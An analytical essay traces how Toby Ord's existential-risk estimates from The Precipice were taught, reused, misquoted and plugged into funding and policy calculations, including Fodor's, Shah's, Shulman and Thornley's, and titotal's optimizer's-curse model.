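Many people have come across Ord's book through a course. The *Syllabus* on The Precipice's website divides existential risk into ten topics for schools, universities and reading groups, with the book as the central text. Harvard Effective Altruism's *The Precipice Fellowship*, a seven-week programme for students of any subject, was still running in autumn 2023. In another programme, groups of four to eight spend eight weeks on the book, and new rounds start every three months. *Existential Risk*, an introductory sequence on the forum, offers a free copy of the book to anyone who doesn't have one.

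The book also reached ordinary university teaching. In *Example syllabus existential risks*, a lecturer at Groningen and LMU Munich recommends it as a textbook because it makes the topics and a natural order for them easy to identify. *The End of the World*, a university course from spring 2021, opened with parts of the book's introduction and first two chapters. Students then read two chapters by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how vivid examples distort people's sense of risk, which gave them a reason to doubt judgements of risk, including Ord's, soon after reading his.

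However, a course can assign the book without teaching its figures. Ord's table is in the sixth chapter, but *Our final century?*, a unit in the Effective Altruism Handbook, assigns the second. It also assigns the 80,000 Hours article, but tells students to stop at the heading "What's the total risk of human extinction if we add everything together?", just above Ord's table. Whether or not anyone intended it, students who follow the instructions read the argument for taking the risks seriously without seeing his numbers.

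Some organisers tried to offer other views. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022) describes an eight-week course that starts from the key ideas of Ord's book, though it notes in its outline of the first week that not everyone shares them. The seventh week covers alternatives to Ord's framework, including a paper called "Democratising Risk". One reader objected that the course content was almost entirely effective-altruist, apart from just under half of that week. An organiser agreed that they could have included less writing by Ord and Bostrom.

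Very many people who entered the field after 2020 encountered the book through these courses, and later surveys and databases collect estimates from these same people. The courses do not show that anyone copied an estimate from the book.

### A rule of thumb of 10 per cent

In July 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, took questions on the forum about a podcast interview in which he had criticised the classic arguments for AI risk. In these arguments, associated with Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a very capable AI system seizes power in pursuit of goals that people do not share. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He thought this was at the low end for people working on AI safety but still high enough to justify a lot of work. Aird replied that, of the people who had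 published an estimate, only Fodor had given a lower one. He added that he did not mean an outlying estimate deserved more suspicion.

Another commenter recalled Garfinkel saying that his estimate had dropped by an order of magnitude, and inferred that it had once been between 1 and 10 per cent. The commenter thought this earlier estimate resembled Ord's figure, and suggested as a rule of thumb that people convinced by the classic arguments should give about 10 per cent, while those who were unconvinced but still expected AI to become very powerful should give about 1 per cent.

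The proposal made Ord's estimate a standard for other people's estimates. It had little support even as a summary of the two men's views, because Ord's figure is at the top of the range inferred for Garfinkel, and the two worked at the same institute. Garfinkel replied that the numbers sounded reasonable, but joked that this was no surprise, since they were roughly his own. He also suspected that accepting the classic arguments might justify a much higher figure, and believed that Ord had reached his own figure by weighing several views.

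If Garfinkel was right about Ord's method, the rule misuses the 10 per cent. Suppose Ord gave equal weight to being convinced and unconvinced, and put the risk at 1 per cent if unconvinced. To average 10 per cent, he would have to put it at 19 per cent if convinced:

0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 1% = 10%

An average over both positions cannot also be the right number for people who hold only one. The rule would also make later agreement useless as evidence of the size of the risk. If everyone who found the arguments convincing gave 10 per cent by convention, a hundred matching estimates would show only that a hundred people found the arguments convincing. There is no sign that the rule caught on under that description, but the exchange shows how easily one person's estimate became advice about what others should believe.

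The following passages show how Ord's wording changed as people reused it. The third comes from a summary of the book posted on the forum.

| Where the figure appears | Wording | Credits Ord? | Caveats that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast page, Wiblin and colleagues | "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century" | Yes | None in the passage |
| Article, 80,000 Hours | "his guess at our total existential risk this century as 1 in 6" | Yes | Roughness; wider than extinction |
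| Forum summary of the book | "the total extinction risk is one in six this century" | Yes | Assumes that people respond |
| Question to Garfinkel | "your estimate of existential catastrophe from AI should be around 10%" | Yes | None |
| Reader's comment on the article | "Solving 1-in-10 risks" | No | None |

The podcast page gives humanity's future a one-in-six chance of "being extinguished", which is close to Ord's definition, though a quick reader will probably think of extinction. The forum summary keeps the assumption about people's response but omits the definition, while the 80,000 Hours article does the reverse.

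### The case for deferring to Ord

Using Ord's figures can still be reasonable. A person choosing a career or a charity needs some idea of how the risks compare, and his table was the fullest comparison available in 2020. Aird thought expert estimates would plausibly predict the future better than those most of his readers could produce without a lot of work, and few readers had spent as many years on the subject as Ord.

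Nobody can check how well calibrated Ord is on this kind of question. A commenter on Aird's first post observed that Ord's table has too few events for such a test, and that most are very unlikely or far in the future. At best, someone could test him on other questions and hope that his skill carries over. Aird cited work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' forecasts were often unreliable even a few years ahead.

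Another benefit of a shared figure, even a wrong one, is that it gives people something definite to dispute. Another commenter, Tobias, thought Ord's estimates were too high because it seemed to him very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote villages and submarines. He also argued that if engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories each had roughly a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, smaller versions that killed perhaps a tenth of humanity should be much more common, yet they do not appear in the historical record.

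One reply was that some dangers have no common smaller version. An AI system able and willing to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone, and so would a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. Aird was less sure about AI, because he thought some scenarios would cause partial disasters. But he argued that the largest risks come from technologies that are new or do not yet exist, so their smaller versions have not had time to occur. The objection therefore counts more against a high estimate for existing dangers than against one for future technology.

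### Fodor's alternative and later criticism

In a review posted on the forum in 2020, Fodor objected to how little Ord explained his estimates. Ord writes in the book that his probabilities are not simply a summary of the information and arguments in his chapters, because he knows more than fits into a few pages. Fodor found this unsatisfactory in a book of more than 400 pages, and argued that nobody can properly scrutinise a number without knowing how its author reached it. Ord's podcast breakdown of the AI figure partly answers the complaint, but only for that figure.

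Fodor therefore set out his own estimates step by step. He gave AGI an even chance of arriving within the century. He then put three further steps at 10 per cent each: that the system could gain power over humanity, that it would have a reason to, and that it would either cause extinction or keep its dominance for good:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor's first factor is the same as Ord's, so they disagree only about what happens after AGI arrives. Ord puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent, while Fodor's last three factors multiply to 0.1 per cent. Fodor argues that humans dominate the Earth through cooperation and accumulated knowledge as well as individual intelligence, and that Stalin and Genghis Khan were not the cleverest people of their times. Fodor also objects that Ord assumes a system that maximises a fixed reward, though people often settle for what is good enough,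 and that a ruling AI's values might change, so a bad outcome need not last.

For engineered pandemics, Fodor multiplied five steps. He gave a 1 per cent chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible at all, 10 per cent that anyone could make it within a century, 20 per cent that someone would make and release it, and 10 per cent each that public-health measures and medicine would fail:

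0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

He reasoned that even Ebola, at its worst, kills about 90 per cent of those it infects, whereas more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity would have to die to leave fewer than 7,000 survivors. His figure differs from Ord's partly because he left out unrecoverable collapse.

Laying out the steps invites criticism of each one, but the choice of steps also affects the answer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, first put his own numbers into Fodor's AI sequence and got about 1 per cent:

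0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.012

He then objected that the sequence imagines a single system taking over. He thought it more realistic that many systems would exist and might seize power together, so he combined the two middle steps into one and gave it a 10 per cent chance:

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.08

Shah reached both 1 per cent and 8 per cent in the same comment, depending on how he divided up the scenario. The 8 per cent is close to Ord's figure and, unlike most later estimates that match Ord's, has its own premises. But Shah chose those premises while replying to a review of Ord's book, when he already knew the one-in-ten figure. His comment is good evidence that a careful person can defend a number near Ord's, but weaker evidence that someone who hadn't seen Ord's number would reach a similar one.

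Another complaint is that Ord is cited for an argument he did not make. In another forum discussion, a user asked for an up-to-date case that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI was especially high, for instance above 10 per cent, and someone suggested *The Precipice*. The user thought Ord's chapter was really good, but pointed out that it argues for only 10 per cent and has about fifteen pages in which to introduce AI to newcomers, so its argument has to be brief. The book is a fair source for what Ord believes, but it does not give the longer argument this user wanted.

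Criticism of the figures has continued. The titles of two later posts that link to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, from 2023 and 2024, ask whether terrorism or war could cause human extinction and answer "not on priors". The title of another, from 2024, asks whether people have exaggerated the risk of extreme nuclear war. "Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?", published in June 2026, uses the optimizer's curse in its analysis, according to its subtitle. The curse affects anyone who picks the largest of several uncertain estimates, because the largest is the most likely to be too high. In Ord's table, the largest is the estimate for AI. How far to correct it depends on how reliable his judgement is. Dividing one in ten by 50,000 gives 0.0002 per cent, which would make sense only for someone who started from a very low probability and thought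 Ord's estimate was almost uninformative.

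## Grant rationales and cost-effectiveness calculations

If Ord's estimates are far too high, the mistake costs the most where people have given money because of them. But few funders have published a grant rationale that uses his figures. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder in effective altruism, paid to distribute the book without mentioning its numbers. The FTX Future Fund published its own estimate of the risk from AI and referred to another philosopher's analysis. The clearest use of Ord's figures is in an academic argument about government spending, whose calculations include three of his estimates.

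### Paying for the book

In January 2020, two months before *The Precipice* came out, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $38,350 to the Centre for Effective Altruism to promote it. The centre hoped the book would inform people inside and outside the effective altruism movement about longtermism, the view that making the long-run future go well deserves much more attention. In May 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended up to $24,000 to reimburse the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative for copies to give to conference attendees. Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists the Stanford grant at $9,931, presumably because the copies cost less than the limit.

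The published rationales are a few sentences long, and none contains a probability. They show that Open Philanthropy wanted people to read the book, but not what its staff thought of the one-in-ten estimate. The grants are still relevant to later estimates because they got the book to people likely to work on these risks and answer surveys about them.

### Why rationales rarely contain a probability

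Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, publishes the factors it considers for grants such as its October 2026 support for talks on AI and nuclear risks. They include what would happen without the grant, funding gaps, the strength of the organisation and short-lived chances to influence policy. The probability of a catastrophe is not one of them, so Ord's figures do not appear.

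The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and spends much of the money on AI safety, came slightly closer to using Ord's estimates. Its May 2021 grant recommendations link to Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates*, which includes Ord's figures among many others, but the link doesn't show that they influenced any grant. The managers had little time for cost-effectiveness calculations. According to Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, they tend to spend about an hour on each grant, and most evaluators of such grants rely on expert intuition. The practice is unlikely to change now, since the managers plan to give away the fund's remaining money in a last round in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

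Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave another reason in a 2021 podcast interview, quoted in a comment on titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). She said the organisation's longtermist side used quantitative estimates far less than the side working on nearer-term problems. Her near-termist colleagues could compare hundreds of options, such as work on air pollution in India, by how many lives each dollar improved. On the longtermist side, perhaps ten people in the world were working on a given problem, and most of the effort went into persuading anyone capable that it was reasonable to work on at all.

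The exact risk hardly matters to a funder deciding only whether AI deserves any attention, because 1 per cent and 10 per cent lead to the same answer, as Ord argued in *The Precipice*. The number starts to matter when a funder has to choose between AI and something else, or decide how much to give.

### The Future Fund's 15 per cent

The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the people behind it, thought its probabilities mattered a great deal. In September 2022 it offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) set out the estimates the fund wanted people to challenge.

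| Claim | Fund's estimate | New estimate that would earn $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

AGI here means AI that transforms the economy about as much as cheap software would if it could do any human job. Moving the first estimate below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent would have earned $1.5 million.

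The 15 per cent came from Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund. He described his figures as betting odds he would consider fair and said they were not based on a detailed, well-confirmed model. According to a footnote in the announcement, the estimates are his own subjective probabilities and may not represent the views of the rest of the team or its donors. MacAskill, one of his co-authors, had put the century's total existential risk at 1 per cent around 2020.

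The announcement does not mention Ord. For the 15 per cent, Beckstead pointed to a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who broke the risk from power-seeking AI into premises and gave each a probability. Beckstead found those probabilities reasonable, though he thought Carlsmith's final figure was perhaps somewhat low. He said he would probably change his own estimate if someone persuaded him that the premises were much more or less likely. When a commenter said he couldn't tell which beliefs were behind the estimate, Beckstead referred him to Carlsmith again.

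The 15 per cent may be derived from Carlsmith's estimates. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) reports that Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that advanced planning systems would be feasible to build by 2070, and put the existential risk from them by then at more than 10 per cent. Dividing 10 by 65 gives just over 15 per cent. But Beckstead did not present this calculation, and "feasible to build" is a weaker condition than the arrival of AGI as the fund defined it, so the match could be accidental.

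At first sight the fund seems more worried than Ord, with 15 per cent against his 10. But its figure assumes that AGI arrives, and Ord's corresponding figure is 20 per cent. To get an unconditional estimate, suppose that AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived before 2100:

0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09

The result is close to one in ten, but the fund is more confident than Ord that AGI will arrive and less pessimistic about what happens next. On the published evidence, the 15 per cent does not come from Ord. But it isn't a fully separate estimate, because Beckstead relied on Carlsmith. Treating Beckstead and Carlsmith as independent supporters of a figure near 10 per cent therefore counts much of the same reasoning twice.

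The fund also disagreed with Ord about how much precision matters. It offered half a million dollars for moving its estimate from 15 per cent to 7 or 35, a little more than a factor of two in either direction. Ord says his own estimates could be wrong by a factor of three. The fund said better answers would affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests it expected to act differently on estimates that Ord would treat as practically the same.

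Nobody found out whether it would have done so. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, the team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest.

### A case for government spending that uses Ord's figures

Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count. Longtermists usually appeal to the enormous number of people who might live if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is too demanding for a democratic government, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They rely instead on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a government estimates how much its present citizens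 gain from a lower chance of being killed.

They therefore need an estimate of that chance. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people and take three estimates from Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, each over a century. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

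1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

A constant risk that adds up to 17 per cent over a century is about 1.85 per cent per decade. World population is projected to stay below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed five billion would kill at least five-ninths of humanity. If everyone is equally exposed, each American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is

5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%

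Shulman and Thornley round this to 1 per cent, about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

They mention many other estimates, including the 2008 Oxford survey, forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, Carlsmith's report and a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, but use none of them in the calculation. They even use Ord's 5 per cent for nuclear war, though their own estimate is about 3 per cent. They explain that they lack the space to assess the evidence in detail, so they start from published estimates. Borrowing openly like this is reasonable in a policy paper. They report that their own estimate of existential risk from AI is close to Ord's, but only sketch the case for it.

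Ord's 10 per cent for AI includes takeovers in which the AI system keeps people alive. These aren't global catastrophes by Shulman and Thornley's definition because they would not kill five billion people. Shulman and Thornley note that the pandemic figure should be higher, since an engineered pandemic could kill billions without ending humanity's prospects, but they do not lower the AI figure to exclude such takeovers. If half the AI catastrophes Ord has in mind left most people alive, the input for AI would be 5 per cent and the total about 12.5 per cent.

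Their 17 per cent is close to Ord's one in six, or 16.7 per cent, only by accident, and it does not independently support his figure because its largest component is his own estimate for AI, taken from the same page of his book. It also replaces his 0.1 per cent for existential catastrophe from nuclear war with his 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, and leaves out both catch-all rows of his table.

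### Replacing 10 per cent with 3 and with 1

The formula is simple enough for anyone to test how much the conclusion depends on Ord's estimate for AI. The table below varies that estimate and keeps the rest of Shulman and Thornley's calculation fixed. It also adds a made-up programme, to show what the change would mean for a budget. The programme costs $1 billion and removes one-hundredth of whichever risk the government uses it against. If the AI risk is 10 per cent, the programme removes ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of it, at $100 million each.

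| AI risk over a century | All three risks over a century | An American's risk of death in the next decade | Cost per basis point of AI risk | AI's rank among the three causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.1% | 1.03% | $100 million | First |
| 3% | 10.6% | 0.62% | $333 million | Joint second |
| 1% | 8.8% | 0.51% | $1 billion | Third |

The same programme costs $200 million per basis point for nuclear war and $333 million for engineered pandemics. These figures are not adjusted for the small overlap between the risks.

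Dividing the AI estimate by ten only halves the overall risk of death, which would still be about five times the risk from car accidents. The general argument for spending more therefore still holds. Shulman and Thornley point out that it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value.

How to divide the money is much less certain. Reducing AI risk by a basis point becomes ten times as expensive, and AI drops from the best of the three causes to the worst. AI loses first place when its estimated risk falls to 5 per cent, which is well within the margin Ord gives for his own estimate. A government that used his best guess would put AI first, but it would put nuclear war first if it used the bottom of his range.

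The ranking also depends on which outcome the government wants to avoid. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent, at which the programme would cost $10 billion per basis point. Someone who cares only about existential catastrophe would then prioritise AI over nuclear war even if the risk from AI were 1 per cent, though engineered pandemics would rank above both.

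### How much to pay for a basis point

The worked example assumes that $1 billion can remove one-hundredth of a risk. Nobody knows whether it can, and proposed prices for reducing risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) differ by far more than a factor of ten.

In July 2026, Sempere published *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote for SoGive, a group that assesses charities. He lists earlier estimates of how much a funder should pay to lower the chance of existential catastrophe by one basis point. One forum user suggested $100 million to $1 billion based on gut feeling. Another reached $3.5 billion from the value of saving people alive today, and Sempere himself once said more than $70 billion. Open Philanthropy had mentioned $200 trillion for saving the world, which works out to $20 billion per basis point.

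An earlier calculation in *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* multiplies the lives at stake by £5,000, SoGive's standard for a good price per life saved. The result ranges from £4 billion to £2.5 × 10⁵⁵, depending on how many future people count. All the money in the world totals between £10¹³ and £10¹⁴.

Calculations like this don't need Ord's figures, because they put a value on each basis point of risk removed, whatever the total risk. Sempere thinks they also confuse what something is worth with what a sensible buyer would pay. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him in better work and mental health, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. A funder with a limited budget likewise wants the cheapest reductions available, however valuable each one is.

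His own lower threshold does use the total level of risk. He reasons that it would be a good outcome if people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero, so they should be willing to pay at least

money available ÷ total risk

per unit. He puts the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7 to 30 per cent over roughly the next century, which gives an average of about $5.4 million per basis point. The range for the risk is his own guess. He does not name Ord, though he suggests that anyone who wants to replicate the range could combine earlier estimates, and he gives Aird's database as an example. Ord's figures are at most one of several influences here.

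Combining Ord's one in six with $9 billion, the middle of Sempere's funding range, also happens to give $5.4 million. Lowering Ord's AI estimate to 1 per cent reduces his total to about 9.6 per cent and raises the threshold to $9.3 million. Under this formula, a funder who came to believe that AI was safer would accept worse value for money, because the same budget would have less risk to remove. A change in Ord's estimate can therefore make funders more willing to pay in one model and less willing in another.

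Sempere also sets an upper limit of around $3 billion per basis point, based on a project employing 10 to 100 million people, and advises funders to reject anything more expensive. He places technical AI safety research between the two thresholds, at a median of about $27 million per basis point. For this estimate, he assumes that the AI safety field as a whole has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. The top of that range is impossible if AI never posed more than a 1 per cent risk.

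Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has a model for comparing work on existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare. By Sempere's account, its default settings include a 0.6 per cent reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. The settings he describes specify the size of the reduction directly and don't use Ord's estimates. Sempere converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point, which appears to be a mistake. If the reduction is 0.6 percentage points, it is 60 basis points, and each costs between $133 million and $333 million, about 80 times as much as Sempere's figure. This is a larger difference than replacing Ord's 10 per cent with 1 per cent makes anywhere in the worked example.

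### The optimizer's curse

Even a funder who only wants to rank the risks may be misled by the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the largest of several uncertain estimates to be too high even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose the true risk from one threat is 0.25 per cent and from another 1 per cent. An evaluator gets the second about right, at 1.1 per cent, but overestimates the first eightfold, at 2 per cent. Because of this error, the first threat is ranked above the second.

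The blogger titotal modelled what this could do to a list like Ord's. The post opens with his table, but the model doesn't use his numbers as inputs. It has four steps:

1. Draw 100 threats whose true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, so that threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. About 68 per cent of the estimates end up within a factor of 100 of the truth, and errors in either direction are equally likely.
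3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare it with its true probability.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

In the median run, the estimate for the top threat was more than 50,000 times too high. In one run, the evaluator would have given the top threat a 6.64 per cent chance of destroying humanity when its true chance was 0.00002 per cent.

Nearly all of this comes from the assumed errors. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.46 standard deviations above the middle. Here one standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error in a typical run is about

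10^(2.46 × 2) ≈ 83,000

The top threat's error comes close to this limit because the true probabilities differ too little to affect the ranking much. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 1,000 for ten threats, which is roughly what titotal found.

Ord's own margin of error, a factor of three, has a much smaller effect. If that is one standard deviation, the largest error among ten threats is typically a factor of about 5, which would lower his one in ten to about 2 per cent at worst. titotal argues that threats someone considered and dropped also count towards the total, and with 100 threats the factor rises to about 15. The dispute is therefore mostly about how accurate an estimator like Ord is. titotal's evidence for large errors is the spread of survey answers reported in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, where AI experts put the chance of extinction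 within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Many of them must be badly wrong, but the spread doesn't measure the error of one person who has studied the subject for years.

The model's results also depend on the true probabilities it assumes. Under titotal's settings, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1 per cent is only about one in 1,000. A commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model excludes dangerous threats by assumption and has no process by which people learn from evidence. titotal acknowledged choosing the minimum so that the highest estimates would resemble published ones. The model can show how a figure like Ord's might arise if the true risk were much lower, but it can't establish that the risk is in fact lower.

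Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought the parameters fully explained the result, because the true risks covered about two orders of magnitude and the errors about eight. titotal reran the model with true risks that varied much more and somewhat smaller errors. The median overestimate fell to a factor of just over 100. Correcting for that would still reduce a one-in-ten estimate to less than one in 1,000. titotal also acknowledged that the curse is weaker if the errors are correlated. Ord's errors probably are correlated, since someone who is too pessimistic about pandemics may well be too pessimistic about AI.

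Several groups put AI near the top of their lists, which would be surprising if random errors decided the order. titotal attributed the agreement to an information cascade, in which early researchers overestimated the risk and a closely knit community passed the mistake on. Jack_S replied that several people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked it, and that most people who adopted the belief did so because they found the arguments convincing. Neither produced a record of who had seen which estimates beforehand. The curse can explain why the first high estimate was too high, but showing that later estimates share its error would require evidence that they borrowed from it.

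Correcting for the optimizer's curse need not change where a funder gives. The commenter MaxReith pointed out that when all the estimates are equally unreliable, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though its true risk is probably much lower. The best choice can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. When titotal made half the threats more speculative than the rest, the leading speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-studied one but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal remarks that someone who started from Ord's numbers but considered the AI estimate much less certain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater threat.

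Funders can also protect themselves by not giving everything to the top-ranked cause. In a reply to titotal, Ben_West suggested that Open Philanthropy's practice of dividing its money among different worldviews partly protects it against errors of this kind, though he doubted that the division was exactly right. A funder who spreads money this way loses less if Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI is far too high, but also does less about AI if the estimate is correct.

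## Newspapers, podcasts and reference sites

Funders rarely published Ord's figures, but journalists, bloggers and politicians have quoted them since his book came out. They usually quote the one-in-six figure and nearly always credit Ord. But many misstate what he estimated, most often by replacing existential catastrophe with human extinction, and hardly any mention that he had already allowed for people's efforts to prevent catastrophe.

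### Launch coverage in 2020

*The Precipice* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, and Ord's material on disease drew some of the earliest attention. According to Wiblin and colleagues, an extract about pandemics was the most-read article on the Guardian's US site on launch day.

Chivers (2020) reviewed the book in *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, published in the 7 March issue of the British magazine The Spectator. He correctly defined existential risk as the risk that everyone dies "or at least that our future will be irrevocably lessened". Near the end, he wrote that Ord was cautiously optimistic that humanity would survive but saw "about a one in six chance that we won't". This came five paragraphs after the definition, so a reader could easily take the figure as the chance that everyone dies.

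Chivers's review, one of the first, left out Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI. Chivers instead gave about one in 20, which he took from surveys of researchers, and the magazine repeated this number in large type as something researchers "now believe". The figure was half of Ord's and was for a narrower outcome.

The 80,000 Hours podcast page, which gives a "1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century", has the same date as the review. The change also happened in the interview. Koehler asked Ord why he gave natural pandemics a one-in-10,000 chance "of causing extinction" and engineered ones a one-in-30 chance. Ord answered without correcting the word, and talked about how hard it would be for an escaped disease to kill everyone in the world. He also gave the period as "this century" at one point, although the table in his book covers the next hundred years.

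He was just as informal in an interview that the University of Oxford's alumni magazine published on 2 April, where he put the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years" at about one in six. He then explained that an existential catastrophe means either that everyone is killed or that civilisation collapses beyond recovery, but he left out permanent dystopia. Journalists who wrote "extinction" simplified only a little more than Ord did.

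The Oxford interview also contains a less common mistake. Rees had put the chance of civilisation collapsing this century at one in two, and Ord explained that this included collapses that people might recover from. Ord guessed that Rees would have put the chance of extinction below one in six. The interviewer concluded that Ord thought the risk had risen since Rees's book, but Ord had only compared two people's estimates.

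The most careful launch coverage was *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, published the same spring by the American news site AlterNet. It gives a "(very rough)" one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, credits the estimate to Ord, and mentions both unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. It also gives his one in ten for AI as the chance of an existential catastrophe. A review of Ord's book in the academic journal Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also states both the outcome and the period. Lack of space doesn't justify leaving these out, since "existential catastrophe within the next 100 years" fits into one clause.

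In June, the magazine of the London policy institute Chatham House published a review titled *How to avoid extinction* (Raines 2020). The magazine introduced it as being about "one man's calculation of humanity's survival chances". This makes clear that the estimates are one person's, but "calculation" suggests firmer arithmetic than Ord used, since he described his estimates as subjective.

### One politician, several appearances

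After the launch, much of the public use of the figure in Australia came from Andrew Leigh, an economist who entered the country's parliament in 2010. In an article for the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, he introduced his 2021 book on existential risk and politics and gave one in six as Ord's estimate for "a species-ending event in the next century". That wording leaves out collapse and dystopia, which Ord's estimate includes, because neither need end the species.

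Leigh used the figure again in a speech in Melbourne in 2023. The speech prompted Steven Stern, a professor of data science at Bond University, to write *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (Stern, 2023). Stern credits Ord with an estimate of "existential catastrophe" in his second sentence, but the headline changes this to extinction, and he later treats Ord's table as a list of potential extinction events.

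Stern's main objection is that nobody can check Ord's calibration the way they could check a weather forecaster's, because extinction can happen only once. He suggests treating the table mainly as a ranking of the risks, though he would put AI much lower.

The asteroid row is an exception, because the Moon's craters record how often large rocks hit. Stern cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti that puts the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about one in 300 million, compared with Ord's one in a million. Using Salotti's figure would not noticeably change Ord's overall estimate of one in six.

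Stern wrote the article for The Conversation, which publishes work by academics and lets other outlets reprint it. Phys.org, ScienceAlert and the South African site Stuff reprinted the article. The magazine Inverse also ran it, under the title *The Moon's Craters May Help Humans Predict Our Chances Of Extinction*, although the article is about how little anyone can predict those chances. A search for the figure will find all five copies, but they count as only one article, which criticizes the figure.

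In May 2026 Leigh, by then a minister in the Treasury portfolio, gave a public lecture on the economics of human extinction, published by the Australian Treasury as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He defined extinction as "the complete loss of our species", with no survivors and no recovery, and then gave one in six as Ord's odds of "such a catastrophe" in the next hundred years. This is the clearest misstatement in any of these versions, because he had just defined the outcome more narrowly than Ord's estimate does. He later allowed that a catastrophe with survivors could belong in the same category if it permanently ruled out recovery, but he did not return to the figure.

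Leigh then added that "surveys of experts have come up with similar figures". He doesn't name a survey there, but cites a 2021 work by Newberry, which he also cites for an estimate of how many people might live in the future. The 2008 Oxford survey, with its median of 19 per cent from perhaps 13 people, would fit his description better than the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose median expert gave a figure too low to match, 6 per cent for extinction by 2100.

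The news agency AAP reported the lecture in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, quoting the definition and the one-in-six estimate together. The headline could cause further confusion, because a hurried reader might take one in six as the chance of extinction from AI. Leigh (2026) also released the lecture as a 41-minute podcast episode on 26 May.

The book, the article, two speeches, a news report and a podcast all come from one politician who read Ord, so they are not evidence of wide circulation.

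### Scott Alexander's 16 per cent

Scott Alexander made a similar change in 2023 in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and it affected a numerical comparison. He wrote that Ord had estimated "a 16% total chance of extinction by 2100". He compared this figure with the 2022 tournament's medians and found that it was 16 times the estimate from superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 2.5 times the experts' estimate.

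The period is the smaller problem. Ord's hundred years run to 2120, and at a constant yearly rate his estimate for the 80 years to 2100 is

1 − (5/6)^0.8 ≈ 0.136

The outcome matters more. The tournament counted as extinction only a fall in the world's population below 5,000, as Alexander himself explains. Ord's figure also includes disasters that leave millions alive. Ord's total doesn't show how much of it is extinction, but suppose for illustration that half is. The comparable estimate would then be

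1 − (11/12)^0.8 ≈ 0.067

This is nearly the same as the experts' 6 per cent and a little under seven times the superforecasters' 1 per cent. Ord and the superforecasters would still disagree strongly, but most or all of the apparent gap between Ord and the experts could come from comparing different outcomes.

The post first gave the date as 2020, judging by a reader's comment that quotes the sentence. The reader had followed the link to Ord's book and asked whether he was predicting a 16 per cent chance of extinction within nine months. Alexander's post now gives the date as 2100. The wrong date was easier to notice than the word "extinction", which looks natural in a sentence about existential risk.

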